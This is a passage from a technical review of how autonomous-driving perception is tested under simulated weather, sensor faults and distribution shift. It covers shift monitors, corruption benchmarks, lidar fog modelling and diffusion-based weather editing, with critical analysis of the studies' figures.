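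Ramakrishna and colleagues chose values for features such as precipitation and brightness in each test scene. They trained a steering network on two CARLA scenes and ran it in others. At 60 per cent precipitation, which was outside the training range, its steering errors made the car crash into a side wall. In another scene, the network steered accurately until brightness jumped from 20 to 50 per cent after ten seconds, then steered wrongly.

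The CODiT drives show the difference between a shift away from the training data and a change relative to the last few frames. A jump in brightness is both, but a slow ramp may never produce a noticeable change between neighbouring frames. In 16 frames, the weather or light setting moves through 8 per cent of its range on a linear ramp of 200 frames, but less than 1 per cent on a ramp of 2,000. A monitor that compares only recent frames could therefore miss the slower ramp even after it reaches dense fog, so it also needs a fixed reference from the training data.

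The synthetic driving dataset *SHIFT*, published in 2022, includes both sudden and continuous changes in cloud cover, rain, fog, time of day, and the density of vehicles and pedestrians. It suits research on models that adapt as conditions change. But a monitor might react to a crowded street, so a tester would still need sequences with constant traffic and time of day to attribute an alarm to the weather.

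### Slow change across many trips

Some shifts take days or months. Luo and colleagues give the example of aircraft that repeatedly taxi along runways while their sensors age or the light changes over the day. They tested their method for detecting such shifts on a simulated camera-guided aircraft in gradually worsening conditions and on a robot for space research. It detected the change up to 11 times faster than an earlier method, while limiting the probability of a false alarm to 1 per cent.

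The monitor pairs each new sample with a randomly chosen old one, and a small network guesses which is newer. If nothing has changed, the network can be right only half the time. A running score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.46 after each correct guess and by 0.54 after each wrong one. This score is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value as long as nothing has changed. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 100, because a martingale that starts at 1 and never turns negative has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever getting that high.

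The alarm takes at least 13 guesses to trigger, even if all of them are correct. With 90 per cent of guesses correct, the score reaches 100 after about 17 samples on average. The score tends to grow only if more than 62 per cent of guesses are correct, so it tends to shrink when a slight change in conditions results in 55 per cent correct guesses.

A slow start can therefore delay the alarm even after the change has become obvious. If the network is right 55 per cent of the time for 50 samples and 90 per cent of the time after that, the score has typically fallen to about 0.03 by the end of the first 50. It then needs about 29 more samples to reach 100, compared with only 17 after a sudden change. A test that uses only sudden changes would not reveal this weakness.

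According to Luo and colleagues, older martingale methods also generally work poorly on images and detect a shift only if it affects the prediction they track. A monitor based on steering error, for instance, could miss a loss of contrast that hides pedestrians but doesn't affect steering.

Each sample in this method represents a whole trip, such as one aircraft taxiing to the runway. A fleet could collect seventeen samples in a morning, while one vehicle could take several weeks. Luo and colleagues intend the alarm to guide decisions about later trips and software updates, and advise against using it to trigger a safety manoeuvre during a drive.

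### An alarm about unfamiliar data is not a forecast of a crash

An unfamiliar scene may be harmless. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), a team that includes several of CODiT's developers, show this in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* with a simulated cart that balances a pole. They changed gravity and the pole's length and mass, which made the motion very unlike the training data, but the controller still kept the pole upright in many of these settings.

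Their alternative monitor predicts the car's path and calculates how close the car will come to breaking a safety rule. If the rule requires a gap of at least 2 metres and the smallest predicted gap is 5 metres, the safety margin is 3 metres. The monitor also calculates a range of plausible margins around the predicted one. This range widens after the true margin falls outside it and narrows slightly after the true margin falls inside. Over a long run, the share of true margins that fall outside the range approaches a chosen target, however conditions change.

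That guarantee is weak during a short ramp. With a target of 10 per cent, an initial error setting of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.05, the formula allows the miss rate over 200 predictions to differ from the target by up to 9.5 percentage points. At 20 predictions a second, nearly 20 per cent of the ranges could therefore be wrong over ten seconds, and those errors could all occur while the fog thickens.

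Lin and colleagues tested the method on predicted collisions between a small F1Tenth car and fixed obstacles, and between a race car and moving ones. The monitor had error-free knowledge of the map, the car's state and the obstacles. In fog, perception may fail, and the predicted gap would not account for a pedestrian the camera missed. A car would therefore still need a monitor such as CODiT to check the images.

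The choice of that monitor remains uncertain because most comparisons are small. CODiT, for example, was compared with three competitors on the same edited drives. *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) criticises earlier driving research for testing too few kinds of monitor in too few conditions, and proposes a common benchmark.

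## Camera faults and lidar in bad weather: the corruption benchmarks

The frozen camera in the CODiT tests was a sensor fault rather than a change in the scene. Fog surrounds the car, so it degrades every camera and the lidar together, and it hides distant objects first. Mud on one lens blocks the same part of the image however far away the objects are, and it doesn't affect the other sensors. In fog the car should slow down, while a car with one muddy lens may be able to clean it or rely on a neighbouring camera. Researchers use corruptions to test both kinds of damage.

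### How cameras fail

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) lists the ways each part of a vehicle camera can fail.

| Camera part | Examples of faults | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Lens | Wrong focus, faulty shutter, dirt, raindrops, scratches, ice, flare | Blur, under- or overexposure, covered areas, coloured spots |
| Colour filter over the sensor | Missing or broken filter | Wrong colours |
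| Image sensor | Dead pixels, dust, banding | Black dots, shadows, stripes |
| Image processor | No noise reduction, no correction of colour fringes, no response | Grain, coloured edges, no picture |
| Camera body | Water, heat, electrical overload | Altered picture or none |

They simulated many of these faults in 130 configurations on street photographs from KITTI and ran six car detectors on the altered photographs. The detectors had an average precision of 86 to 90 per cent on clean photographs.

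Dead pixels had little effect. With 500 black pixels scattered over the picture, the worst-affected detector's score fell from 88 to 84 per cent. Blur lowered scores far more. When the program replaced each pixel with the average of a 10 by 10 square, no detector scored above 60 per cent, although a person could still make out the vehicles. That blur is a little stronger than the 7 by 7 blur in Automold's rain. Strong under- or overexposure also cut the scores drastically.

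Ceccarelli and Secci simulated dirt and raindrops on the lens by laying semi-transparent pictures over the photographs. The 36 dirt pictures lowered the scores of the four single-camera detectors by less than 3 points on average. The five raindrop pictures lowered them by about 15 to 20 points, but one detector scored from 21 to 87 per cent depending on which picture was used. A score for "drops on the lens" therefore means little unless the tester also reports how much of the view the drops cover. Unlike real drops, the overlaid ones don't bend light from the scene behind them.

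Two of the detectors measure distance by comparing the pictures from a pair of cameras, and only one camera had the fault. With mild colour fringes in that camera's picture, one detector, DSGN, still scored 58 per cent at outlining cars in the image. Its score for locating them in three dimensions fell from 71 to 1 per cent, probably because edges in the two pictures no longer matched. The other detector's three-dimensional score rose from 58 to 63 per cent when a black line ran down one picture. A black line can't plausibly help, so a difference of a few points in such a test may be chance.

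Ceccarelli and Secci also simulated 17 camera faults on a self-driving car in CARLA. The car made 150 trips without a fault and 150 with each fault, in a town with 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians. It crashed 4 times without a fault, 5 times with one dead pixel and 6 times with banding. Most crashes happened on turns, and the car generally still avoided the vehicle in front. Even with a completely black picture, it finished some trips on straight roads because it drove straight ahead and nothing was in its way, and those trips would count as successes in a test that measured only arrivals.

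None of these simulated faults involves timing. Becker and colleagues' taxonomy includes dropped frames, repeated frames, flicker and an autofocus that keeps searching, but their experiments use single images. Testing for such faults requires video, as in CODiT.

### Fifteen recipes at five severities

Most corruption benchmarks follow a scheme that *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The paper's test set, ImageNet-C, contains 75 altered versions of every test photograph, made by applying 15 types of corruption at five severities each.

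| Group | Recipes |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every pixel value. Its strength is the standard deviation of those amounts, as a share of the range from black to white. YAMLE, a machine-learning library with an adapted copy of the code, uses strengths of 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.18 for severities 1 to 5 on images 64 pixels wide. Severity 3 therefore typically shifts a pixel by 31 grey levels out of 255. On ordinary photographs, Becker and colleagues measured a change at severity 3 equivalent to about 41 levels. The same severity number therefore means different amounts of noise at different image sizes.

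The fog recipe generates a random cloud pattern from a coarse grid of values. It sets each midpoint to the average of its neighbours plus a random offset, then repeats this at half the spacing with a smaller offset. The result looks like drifting mist but, like Automold's fog, does not depend on distance.

The "brightness" corruption only makes the picture brighter. The published code adds 0.1 to the brightness of each pixel at severity 1 and 0.5 at severity 5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and caps the result at 1. A good brightness score therefore shows that a model can handle overexposure, but it is no evidence of how the model performs at dusk or night.

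To score a model on one recipe, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare its errors with those of AlexNet, an older network:

corruption error = 100 × (sum of the model's error rates at severities 1 to 5) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

Hendrycks and Dietterich then averaged the 15 results. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7. But ResNet-50 also had a lower error rate on clean photographs, 23.9 per cent compared with 43.5 for AlexNet. When they measured only the additional errors caused by corruption, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

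Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, adapted the recipes to images of any size and applied them to street photographs from Cityscapes. The average precision of a standard detector fell from 36.4 to 12.2 per cent, a third of its score on clean images. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of simpler everyday photographs, the same type of detector kept 60 per cent of its clean score. They note that Cityscapes contains many small objects.

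They also trained the detector on additional copies of the street photographs, repainted with the textures of random paintings. This raised its score on corrupted images to 17.2 per cent and left its clean score almost unchanged. Only four of the 15 corruption types are weather effects, so a higher average does not necessarily mean better detection in bad weather. But the detector also improved on Foggy Cityscapes, which uses depth to simulate fog, from 18.7 to 26.2 per cent at a visibility of 150 metres.

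### What weather does to a lidar pulse

To add fog to a clear lidar recording, a program processes each recorded point in three steps.

Simulated fog first weakens the lidar echo. The light crosses the fog twice, so an object at distance R returns only exp(−2αR) of the light it would return in clear air, where α is the attenuation coefficient (called β in the fog equation for cameras). Even in clear air, echoes weaken with the square of the distance, but the recording already includes that loss.

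The program then calculates the echo from the fog itself. Droplets reflect little light, but those a few metres away are so close that their combined echo can be stronger than the weakened echo from a car behind them. A lidar that reports only the strongest echo then records a point in mid-air and misses the car. Such false points can make a self-driving car brake unnecessarily.

Finally, the program deletes any echo too weak to stand out from the sensor's own noise. The table shows the results of the first and last steps for two surfaces. In clear air, the lidar can detect the darker surface up to 100 metres away and the brighter one, which reflects four times as much light, up to 200 metres away.

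| Visibility | α (per metre) | Range for darker surface | Range for brighter surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0 | 100 m | 200 m |
| 600 m | 0.005 | 70 m | 113 m |
| 150 m | 0.02 | 43 m | 60 m |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 24 m | 31 m |

In the densest fog, the lidar can detect the brighter surface only 7 metres farther away than the darker one. A more powerful laser would extend the range just as little, because the loss grows exponentially with distance.

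Martin Hahner and colleagues published a fog model of this kind in 2021. For each point, it compares the weakened echo from the object with the strongest echo from the fog and keeps the stronger one. Their 2022 snow model scatters individual flakes around the sensor and calculates how they block each beam. It also simulates wet ground, which reflects light differently from a dry road. LISA, another 2021 simulator, places large raindrops or snowflakes at random and compares their echoes with the object's. It averages the weakening of the beam over all particle sizes.

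*Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a lidar benchmark that uses physical simulations to apply 25 corruptions at six severities to 7,481 scenes. *Robo3D* (2023) includes faults in the lidar itself, such as missing beams, incomplete echoes and crosstalk, in which one lidar picks up another's pulses.

### A benchmark for detection in three dimensions

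*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) covers detectors that use cameras, lidar or both to enclose each object in a three-dimensional box. The benchmark has 27 corruptions: four kinds of weather, ten sensor faults, three effects of motion, eight changes to the objects themselves and two misalignments between the sensors. Each corruption has five severities, and its score is the average over all five.

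Dong and colleagues tested 11 detectors on KITTI, 10 on nuScenes and 3 on the Waymo Open Dataset. The table gives the average precision, in per cent, of three detectors on nuScenes. CenterPoint uses only lidar, BEVFormer only cameras, and BEVFusion both.

| Corruption | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFormer (cameras) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 41.7 | 68.5 |
| Snow | 55.9 | 5.7 | 62.8 |
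| Rain | 56.1 | 25.0 | 66.1 |
| Fog | 43.8 | 32.8 | 54.1 |
| Strong sunlight | 54.2 | 41.7 | 64.4 |
| Gaussian noise in lidar | 45.8 | – | 60.6 |
| Gaussian noise in cameras | – | 15.0 | 64.4 |
| Motion blur in cameras | – | 19.8 | 64.7 |
| Narrowed lidar view | 20.8 | – | 27.2 |
| Motion-compensation error | 11.0 | – | 27.6 |

BEVFormer lost 86 per cent of its score in snow, and all the camera-only detectors were fragile. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that reliable detection needs lidar or much more robust camera systems.

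The benchmark ranks motion effects as the greatest threat overall, mainly because of the last row. A car moves while its lidar scans, so software shifts the points to where they would have been if the car had stood still. The test adds random errors of 0.02 to 0.10 to the entries of the rotation matrix used for this correction, which moves a point 50 metres from the car by roughly 1 to 5 metres. Few detectors could work with errors that large, so the ranking reflects the chosen severities as much as it reflects driving conditions.

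The results also depend heavily on the dataset. PointPillars, a lidar detector, lost 53 per cent of its score for cars in KITTI's simulated snow but less than 1 per cent of its overall score on nuScenes. Dong and colleagues suggest that training on nuScenes's rainy recordings had prepared the detectors. But KITTI accepts a car only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 70 per cent, while nuScenes checks only the distance between their centres, so slightly misplaced boxes count against a detector only on KITTI. The simulated snow also came from different programs, LISA for KITTI and Hahner's model for nuScenes. LISA produced KITTI's rain too, at the same precipitation rates as the snow, and each lidar-only detector's rain and snow scores were within 1.1 points of each other, so the snow test adds little to the rain test.

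A detector's results for cars can be a poor guide to its results for pedestrians. In KITTI's simulated fog, the lidar detector PV-RCNN's score fell only from 84.4 to 79.5 per cent for cars, but from 54.5 to 0.67 per cent for pedestrians. The 0.67 is an average over five severities, so the pedestrian score in the thinnest fog can't have been above 3.4 per cent. Visibility in that fog is about 600 metres, and an echo from a person 20 metres away keeps 82 per cent of its strength, which should not make nearly every pedestrian undetectable. The cause is more likely a flaw in the simulated data, or a detector that reacts badly to small changes in the data.

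Randomly deleting lidar points is a much easier test than simulating weather. When Dong and colleagues removed 6 to 30 per cent of all points, the detector SECOND still scored 80.2 per cent for cars on KITTI, compared with 81.6 on complete data. Rain simulated with LISA reduced the score to 52.6. Random deletion thins near and far objects by the same proportion and adds no false points, so a system that passes this test may still fail in rain.

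### Severity 3 fog and severity 3 blur

The ranking of motion above weather assumes that equal severity numbers are comparable. Becker and colleagues tested this assumption for images. They classified each corruption by its cause and visible effect, then measured how much each severity level changes a photograph. They attribute ImageNet-C fog to the environment and Gaussian blur to the sensor or its optics. At severity 3, fog changes pixel values by about 62 grey levels and blur by about 18. But blur has the larger effect on LPIPS, a measure that uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look, scoring 0.40 compared with 0.31 for fog.

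Neither measure predicts how badly a detector will perform. Michaelis and colleagues found that corruptions with larger pixel changes tended to reduce detection performance slightly less. Fog and brightness changes alter the whole image but leave local shapes intact, while impulse noise changes few pixels and severely degrades detection.

On some severity scales, a higher level does not always mean a stronger corruption. Becker and colleagues measured one set of image corruptions designed for research on picture quality and found that its "linear contrast change" almost destroys the picture at severities 2 and 4 but barely alters it at 3. The set's impulse noise leaves the picture unchanged at every level, so any detector would seem unaffected by it. These look like software errors, and a table of detection scores alone would not reveal them.

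The taxonomy doesn't say how often each condition occurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the real world, but their score gives all 15 corruption types equal weight. Suppose detector A misses 10 per cent of cars in fog and 30 per cent behind frosted glass, while detector B does the reverse. With equal weights, both average 20 per cent. But if 99 of every 100 degraded kilometres are foggy, A misses about 10 per cent of cars and B about 30 per cent.

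The cause of a corruption also affects how dangerous it is. A focus fault usually blurs one camera, so another camera or the lidar can often supply the missing information. Fog weakens all the cameras and the lidar for as long as the car stays in it, and also makes the car harder for other drivers to see. Motion blur may last only a few frames. A benchmark of single images scores all three alike because it doesn't record how long a condition lasts or how many sensors it affects.

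### Putting camera and lidar in the same weather

As with CARLA's fog, a test that adds fog only to the camera images shows how a system that fuses camera and lidar data handles a faulty camera, not fog. On KITTI, camera images helped when only the lidar data was noisy, but apparently did harm in fog that affected both sensors. With the lidar noise, the fusion detector Focals Conv scored 82.1 per cent for cars, while the lidar-only PV-RCNN scored 65.1. In the fog, Focals Conv scored 44.6 and PV-RCNN 79.5.

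But the simulated fog differs between the two sensors. At severity 3, the lidar data correspond to a visibility of 150 metres, while the camera images have cloud patterns from the imgaug library and a 30 per cent grey layer added regardless of distance. Some of the fusion detector's loss may therefore come from contradictory data that no real fog would produce. The simulated rain is also mismatched. The lidar rain never exceeds 7.3 millimetres an hour, far below the 25 that Zhang and colleagues use for heavy rain, while the camera images are 30 per cent darker even at the lowest severity.

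A tester can avoid the mismatch in fog by using the same attenuation coefficient for the camera and the lidar. This is a fair approximation because fog droplets are larger than the wavelengths of both visible light and the lidar's infrared beam. For rain, the tester would use the same rainfall rate for both sensors.

Camera and lidar data also have to be synchronised. Dong and colleagues froze the data from one sensor for 2 to 10 frames while the other kept running, and BEVFusion's score fell from 68.5 to 49.0 per cent. The frozen data shows other vehicles in their earlier positions, so the system receives two positions for the same car. A simulation that processes camera and lidar recordings separately can introduce this delay by accident.

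Later benchmarks focus more on combinations of sensors. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) provides a tool that applies weather and other corruptions to both camera and lidar data in nuScenes. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024) tests systems that build detailed road maps while driving. Of its 13 combinations of camera and lidar conditions, seven corrupt one sensor and six corrupt both, so readers can compare the effects.

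In the 2025 benchmark described earlier for its use of Automold, Liao and colleagues applied matching kinds of weather to the camera and lidar data, but the strengths for the two sensors have no common physical scale. They simulated the lidar weather by deleting, stretching and shifting points and adding stray ones. Language-based driving systems, unlike others, sometimes produce no valid path, and ordinary scores skip those cases. The benchmark instead multiplies the error by 1 plus the share of invalid answers, so a system that gives invalid answers in a tenth of cases has its error raised by 10 per cent. This penalty is mild, since a car without a path may be in more danger than one with a slightly wrong path.

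*Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) applies heavy fog, snow and motion blur to both sensors at once. When it tested each sensor separately, corrupting the lidar lowered every fusion system's score more than corrupting the cameras did. This fits with Dong and colleagues' finding that camera-only detectors are fragile, because a fusion system can rely on its lidar when the images are poor. Fusion systems differ in how much they rely on lidar. In Dong and colleagues' tests, camera noise lowered the score of the fusion detector FUTR3D by 12.9 per cent and that of TransFusion by only 2.5 per cent. When motion-compensation errors distorted the lidar data, FUTR3D scored 31.9 per cent, while TransFusion fell to 9.0.

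Researchers still use Dong and colleagues' datasets to compare new detectors, as in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026). A fusion detector that scores a few points higher in the datasets' simulated fog may have learned to handle real fog, or only a mismatch between the fog density simulated for the camera and for the lidar. Repeating the fog test with the same visibility for both sensors would help show which.

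## Generative image editors as weather simulators

The corruption benchmarks apply fixed procedures to every image. A generative image editor takes a clear photograph and a written instruction, such as "add dense fog to the image", and generates a new version of the scene. It can add wet asphalt, snow on roofs and lit street lamps, but it also redraws the cars and pedestrians.

### How a diffusion model edits a picture

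Most of these editors are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture in many small steps:

new picture = √(1 − b) × previous picture + √b × noise

Here b is a small number that sets the amount of noise in each step. After enough steps, only noise is left. A neural network learns to reverse the steps, so it can turn pure noise into a plausible picture. Different starting noise produces a different picture, even with the same instruction.

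For editing, the network also receives the original photograph and the instruction. At each step, it estimates the result with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = estimate without instruction + s × (estimate with instruction − estimate without it)

The *guidance scale* s sets how strongly the editor follows the instruction. If it is too high, the edit can change the shape of the road. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this with InstructPix2Pix, an open model for instruction editing, in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*. A second setting controls how closely the result matches the original photograph, and if it is too high, the edit barely appears.

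### Keeping the road and the objects in place

One remedy is inpainting, in which a mask marks the pixels that the model must not change. Baresi and colleagues use the mask to protect the road and let the model repaint everything else. The road keeps its exact shape but also its clear-weather appearance, so a night scene can contain a sunlit road.

A further step adds noise to the whole inpainted picture and then removes it, which blends the road into its surroundings. The model also receives a map of the edges in the original picture to keep the shapes in place. In dense fog, this map could preserve the outline of a distant car that the fog should hide.

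In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Yoel Shapiro and colleagues at Bosch blend each diffusion image with the CARLA image it came from. The diffusion image makes up 90 per cent of the blend for buildings, 80 per cent for the road, 30 per cent for pedestrians and 10 per cent for cars. This keeps invented cars out of the result, but it also leaves cars in a snowy street with hardly any snow on them.

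### When an edit makes the label false

An edited photograph normally keeps the labels of the original. If the editor removes a pedestrian, the label remains, and the scoring program counts a miss against a detector that correctly reports nothing there. If the editor adds a pedestrian, a correct detection counts as a false alarm, and if it moves one, a correct detection can count as both a miss and a false alarm. An editor can also draw a distant pedestrian more clearly than real fog would allow, which makes the test too easy even though the label is correct.

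False labels matter more as detectors improve. If an editor erases 1 per cent of pedestrians but their labels remain, a detector that misses 20 per cent of the visible pedestrians will appear to miss 20.8 per cent, while one that misses only 0.1 per cent will appear to miss about 1.1 per cent, 11 times its true rate.

In *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, Unai Gurbindo and colleagues checked the edited images by hand, removed those with missing objects or extreme, unrealistic changes, and counted how many they removed. Their counts give the following rejection rates.

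| Condition | Rejected edits of CARLA images | Rejected edits of real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 11.2% | 29.8% |
| Rain | 6.8% | 18.8% |
| Night | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| Snow | – | 10.5% |

Gurbindo and colleagues kept the guidance scale between 1.25 and 2 to limit such errors. Baresi and colleagues used a scale of 10 with the same model, and their automatic check rejected about 48 per cent of the edits. The two studies used different images and different checks, so the higher scale may explain only part of the difference.

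It is hard to check whether an editor has removed objects from a scene when adding fog, because real fog hides objects too. But at a visibility of 150 metres, a car 10 metres away keeps most of its contrast, so if it is missing from the edited image, the editor must have removed it. A car 150 metres away may be missing only because the fog hides it.

### A jury of models judges the weather

In March 2026, Damian Ruck and colleagues at the British testing company Advai published *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, which compares generative editors with rule-based libraries. They took 40 clear-day images from ACDC and used six methods to make fog, rain, snow and night versions of each. Two of the methods were the rule-based libraries imgaug and Albumentations, and the other four were generative editors from OpenAI, Google (Gemini), Alibaba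 (Qwen) and Black Forest Labs (Flux).

Three vision-language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then accepted or rejected each picture. The table gives the percentage of votes to accept. Each figure for a single condition is based on about 120 votes. The whole-number figures are derived from the published averages and rejection counts.

| Images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Average |
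|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 97.5 | 93.3 | 92.5 | 95.8 | 94.8 |
| Gemini | 92.4 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 95.8 | 90.2 |
| OpenAI | 91.6 | 81.7 | 85.8 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
| Flux | 73.9 | 66 | 92.5 | 17.6 | 62.6 |
| imgaug | 61.7 | 19 | 8 | 15.8 | 26.3 |
| Albumentations | 64.2 | 17 | 3.3 | 12.5 | 24.2 |
| Real ACDC images | 99.2 | 93.3 | 91.7 | 100 | 96.1 |

The best editor's acceptance rate was 3.6 times that of the best library, imgaug, but this ratio depends heavily on the jury. Claude and GPT-4o alone give a ratio of 2.6, because they accepted 39 per cent of imgaug's pictures. The Gemini judge accepted 1.3 per cent of them, which gives a ratio of 65. The four editors ranked in the same order with either jury, so their ranking is more reliable than the ratio.

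The comparison with real images is not entirely fair. Judges saw each edited image beside its clear original and had to approve both the weather and the preservation of the scene. They saw each real image alone and assessed only the weather, so the edited images had an additional way to fail. But the editors were instructed to produce visible rain streaks and both falling and lying snow, while some real ACDC images may show only light rain or patchy snow. These differences push the scores in opposite directions by unknown amounts, and Qwen's lead over real snow is only one vote out of 120.

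The instructions also specified mild conditions. The fog had to be "light", and the night scenes needed an evening or twilight atmosphere with objects still clearly visible. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how a detector performs in dense fog or on an unlit road, where it is more likely to fail.

OpenAI and Google each supplied both an editor and a judge, but Ruck and colleagues found no favouritism. They describe the Gemini judge as self-critical because it accepted 74 per cent of Google's edits, while the other two judges accepted 98 per cent. However, it seems to have been strict with every editor, since its acceptance rate was also 35 percentage points below theirs for OpenAI's edits and 15 points below for Qwen's.

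The figures for GPT-4o contradict each other. One table shows that it accepted about 86 per cent of OpenAI's edits. Another gives GPT-4o and Claude an average of 97.5 per cent on the same edits, which is possible only if each accepted at least 95 per cent. The error doesn't affect the ranking, which stays the same when pairs from the same company are left out.

The judges rejected imgaug's pictures mainly because the weather looked artificial, which was the only reason for 97.5 per cent of rejections. They rejected OpenAI's and Qwen's mainly because the scene had changed, which was the only reason for 74 and 67 per cent of rejections respectively. One of Qwen's foggy pictures looked convincing but had lost a black car and a white van in the middle of the road. Overall, the judges objected to changed content in about 11 per cent of their votes on OpenAI's edits and under 4 per cent on Qwen's.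 These rates could be too low, because a judge may overlook a small pedestrian in the distance.

### Distance from real bad-weather images

The Advai study also used a measure that required no judges. CLIP, a neural network trained on pictures and their captions, converts each image into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. The embeddings of real foggy images form a cloud of points. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a new image lies from the centre of that cloud, relative to the cloud's spread in each direction. Ruck and colleagues then subtracted the image's distance to a second cloud, made of all the bad-weather images, so that features common to every street scene largely cancel out.

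By this measure, the generative editors again did better. Their average distances ranged from 46.5 for OpenAI to 99.9 for Flux, compared with 201.5 for imgaug and 299.6 for Albumentations. Held-out real images scored between 0.2 and 3.2, so even the best edits remained easy to tell from real weather.

The gap between edited and real images was largest for night scenes, where the best editor scored 130 and real images scored 2. Ruck and colleagues blame the measure, because some nearly black Flux images scored better than night scenes that all three judges accepted. The instructions may also be responsible, since a twilight image with clearly visible objects should differ from a real night photograph.

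Neither measure involves an object detector, so the study can't show whether the edited weather would impair one as much as real weather does. Simulated weather can look realistic and still affect a detector differently than real weather does. The more realistic-looking rain that Tremblay and colleagues tested lowered a detector's score far more than real rain did.

All four editors date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

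### Edited weather in closed-loop tests

Baresi and colleagues put the editor between a simulator and the driving system, which steers according to the edited images. The simulator still calculates the car's motion and any collisions, so the test doesn't depend on a generative model to get the physics right.

Diffusion models are too slow to edit images during a test run and may draw successive frames quite differently. The team therefore used 2,000 pairs of original and edited images per condition to train a faster network, a CycleGAN. This is a type of generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a second network is trained to distinguish them from the target images. The CycleGAN took 12 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.9 to 2.2 seconds for the diffusion methods. A test run took 16.0 minutes with the CycleGAN, 15.7 minutes without any editing, and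 53 to 77 minutes with the diffusion models. The full evaluation still needed more than 1,000 hours of graphics-processor time.

Baresi and colleagues tested four lane-keeping networks in the Udacity simulator, a simple virtual driving course, under nine conditions created by image editing. The cars left the road or hit something 600 times in 108 runs, compared with 31 times under the simulator's own weather and lighting. They describe this as 20 times as many failures, but they compare totals without accounting for the number of runs in each group.

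| Editing method | Edits rejected by the automatic check | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | about 48% | 411 |
| Inpainting | under 1% | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | 92 |

More than two thirds of the failures occurred with instruction editing, but people also rated its images the least realistic. Many of these failures may have come from the strange images rather than the intended condition. Runs edited to look like a sunny day, summer or afternoon produced 69 failures without any bad weather, which supports this suspicion. Only two of the nine conditions, night and dust storm, mainly concern visibility, while the others include forest, desert and autumn.

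The automatic check compares the road's outline before and after the edit and rejects the image if the two differ too much. In a survey, at least two thirds of participants agreed on whether the road had kept its shape in each of 87 image pairs. The check had wrongly passed 3 of these pairs, which Baresi and colleagues report as a 3 per cent error. But it had passed only 51 pairs in all, so participants considered the road changed in about 6 per cent of the images it passed.

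They then tested InterFuser, a driving system with three cameras and lidar, in CARLA. It ran no red lights and hit no vehicles in the unedited scenes, but ran 25 red lights and hit 3 vehicles in the edited ones. For these tests, the check also covered vehicles, pedestrians, signs and traffic lights. It compares the areas these objects occupy, so it could pass an image in which a traffic light has changed from red to green. The inpainting method protects the lights, but the CycleGAN redraws the whole image and might alter their colour. Someone would need to look at the frames before each infraction to tell a failure of the driving system from a false label.

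The edits can also help in training. After further training on edited images, the lane-keeping networks failed 35 per cent less often on average in the simulator's own conditions, and up to 82 per cent less often in its fog.

Baresi and colleagues left out rain and snow because a slippery road can change the correct steering. But Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, add snow with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL and expect the driving output to stay nearly the same. They treat a large difference as a warning of a crash. In the Udacity simulator, the snow test gave a warning before 141 of 196 crashes, but also gave 72 false alarms. Expecting nearly the same output is reasonable for finding the lane, since snow doesn't move it, but wrong for speed, because a system that correctly slowed down would fail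 the test.

### A pipeline scored on real weather

Shapiro and colleagues combined three of the methods in this reference. CARLA rendered the same drives in clear weather, fog, rain and darkness. A diffusion model then made the images more realistic and added snow, which CARLA lacks. A GAN trained on these image pairs learned to turn real clear photographs into bad-weather ones. The team trained a segmentation network on the resulting images and tested it on real ACDC images. The table gives the network's mIoU scores in per cent.

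| Added to clear training images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.5 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 77.0 | 78.6 | 75.1 |
| Pixel edits | 83.3 | 79.5 | 60.6 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 75.9 |
| Pixel edits and generated images | 83.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 76.5 |
| Real bad-weather images | 85.5 | 82.4 | 62.1 | 82.5 | 78.8 | 78.3 |

The generated images raised the overall score, almost entirely by improving results in clear weather. In fog, rain, snow and darkness, simple pixel edits alone did about as well. Real bad-weather images gave the best results in all four conditions, by an especially wide margin in snow.

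The best synthetic training set for object detection was made without the diffusion model. A detector trained on it reached an average precision of 33.9 per cent in bad weather, compared with 32.5 and 32.8 for two versions made with diffusion, 33.3 for pixel edits and 39.1 for real bad-weather images.

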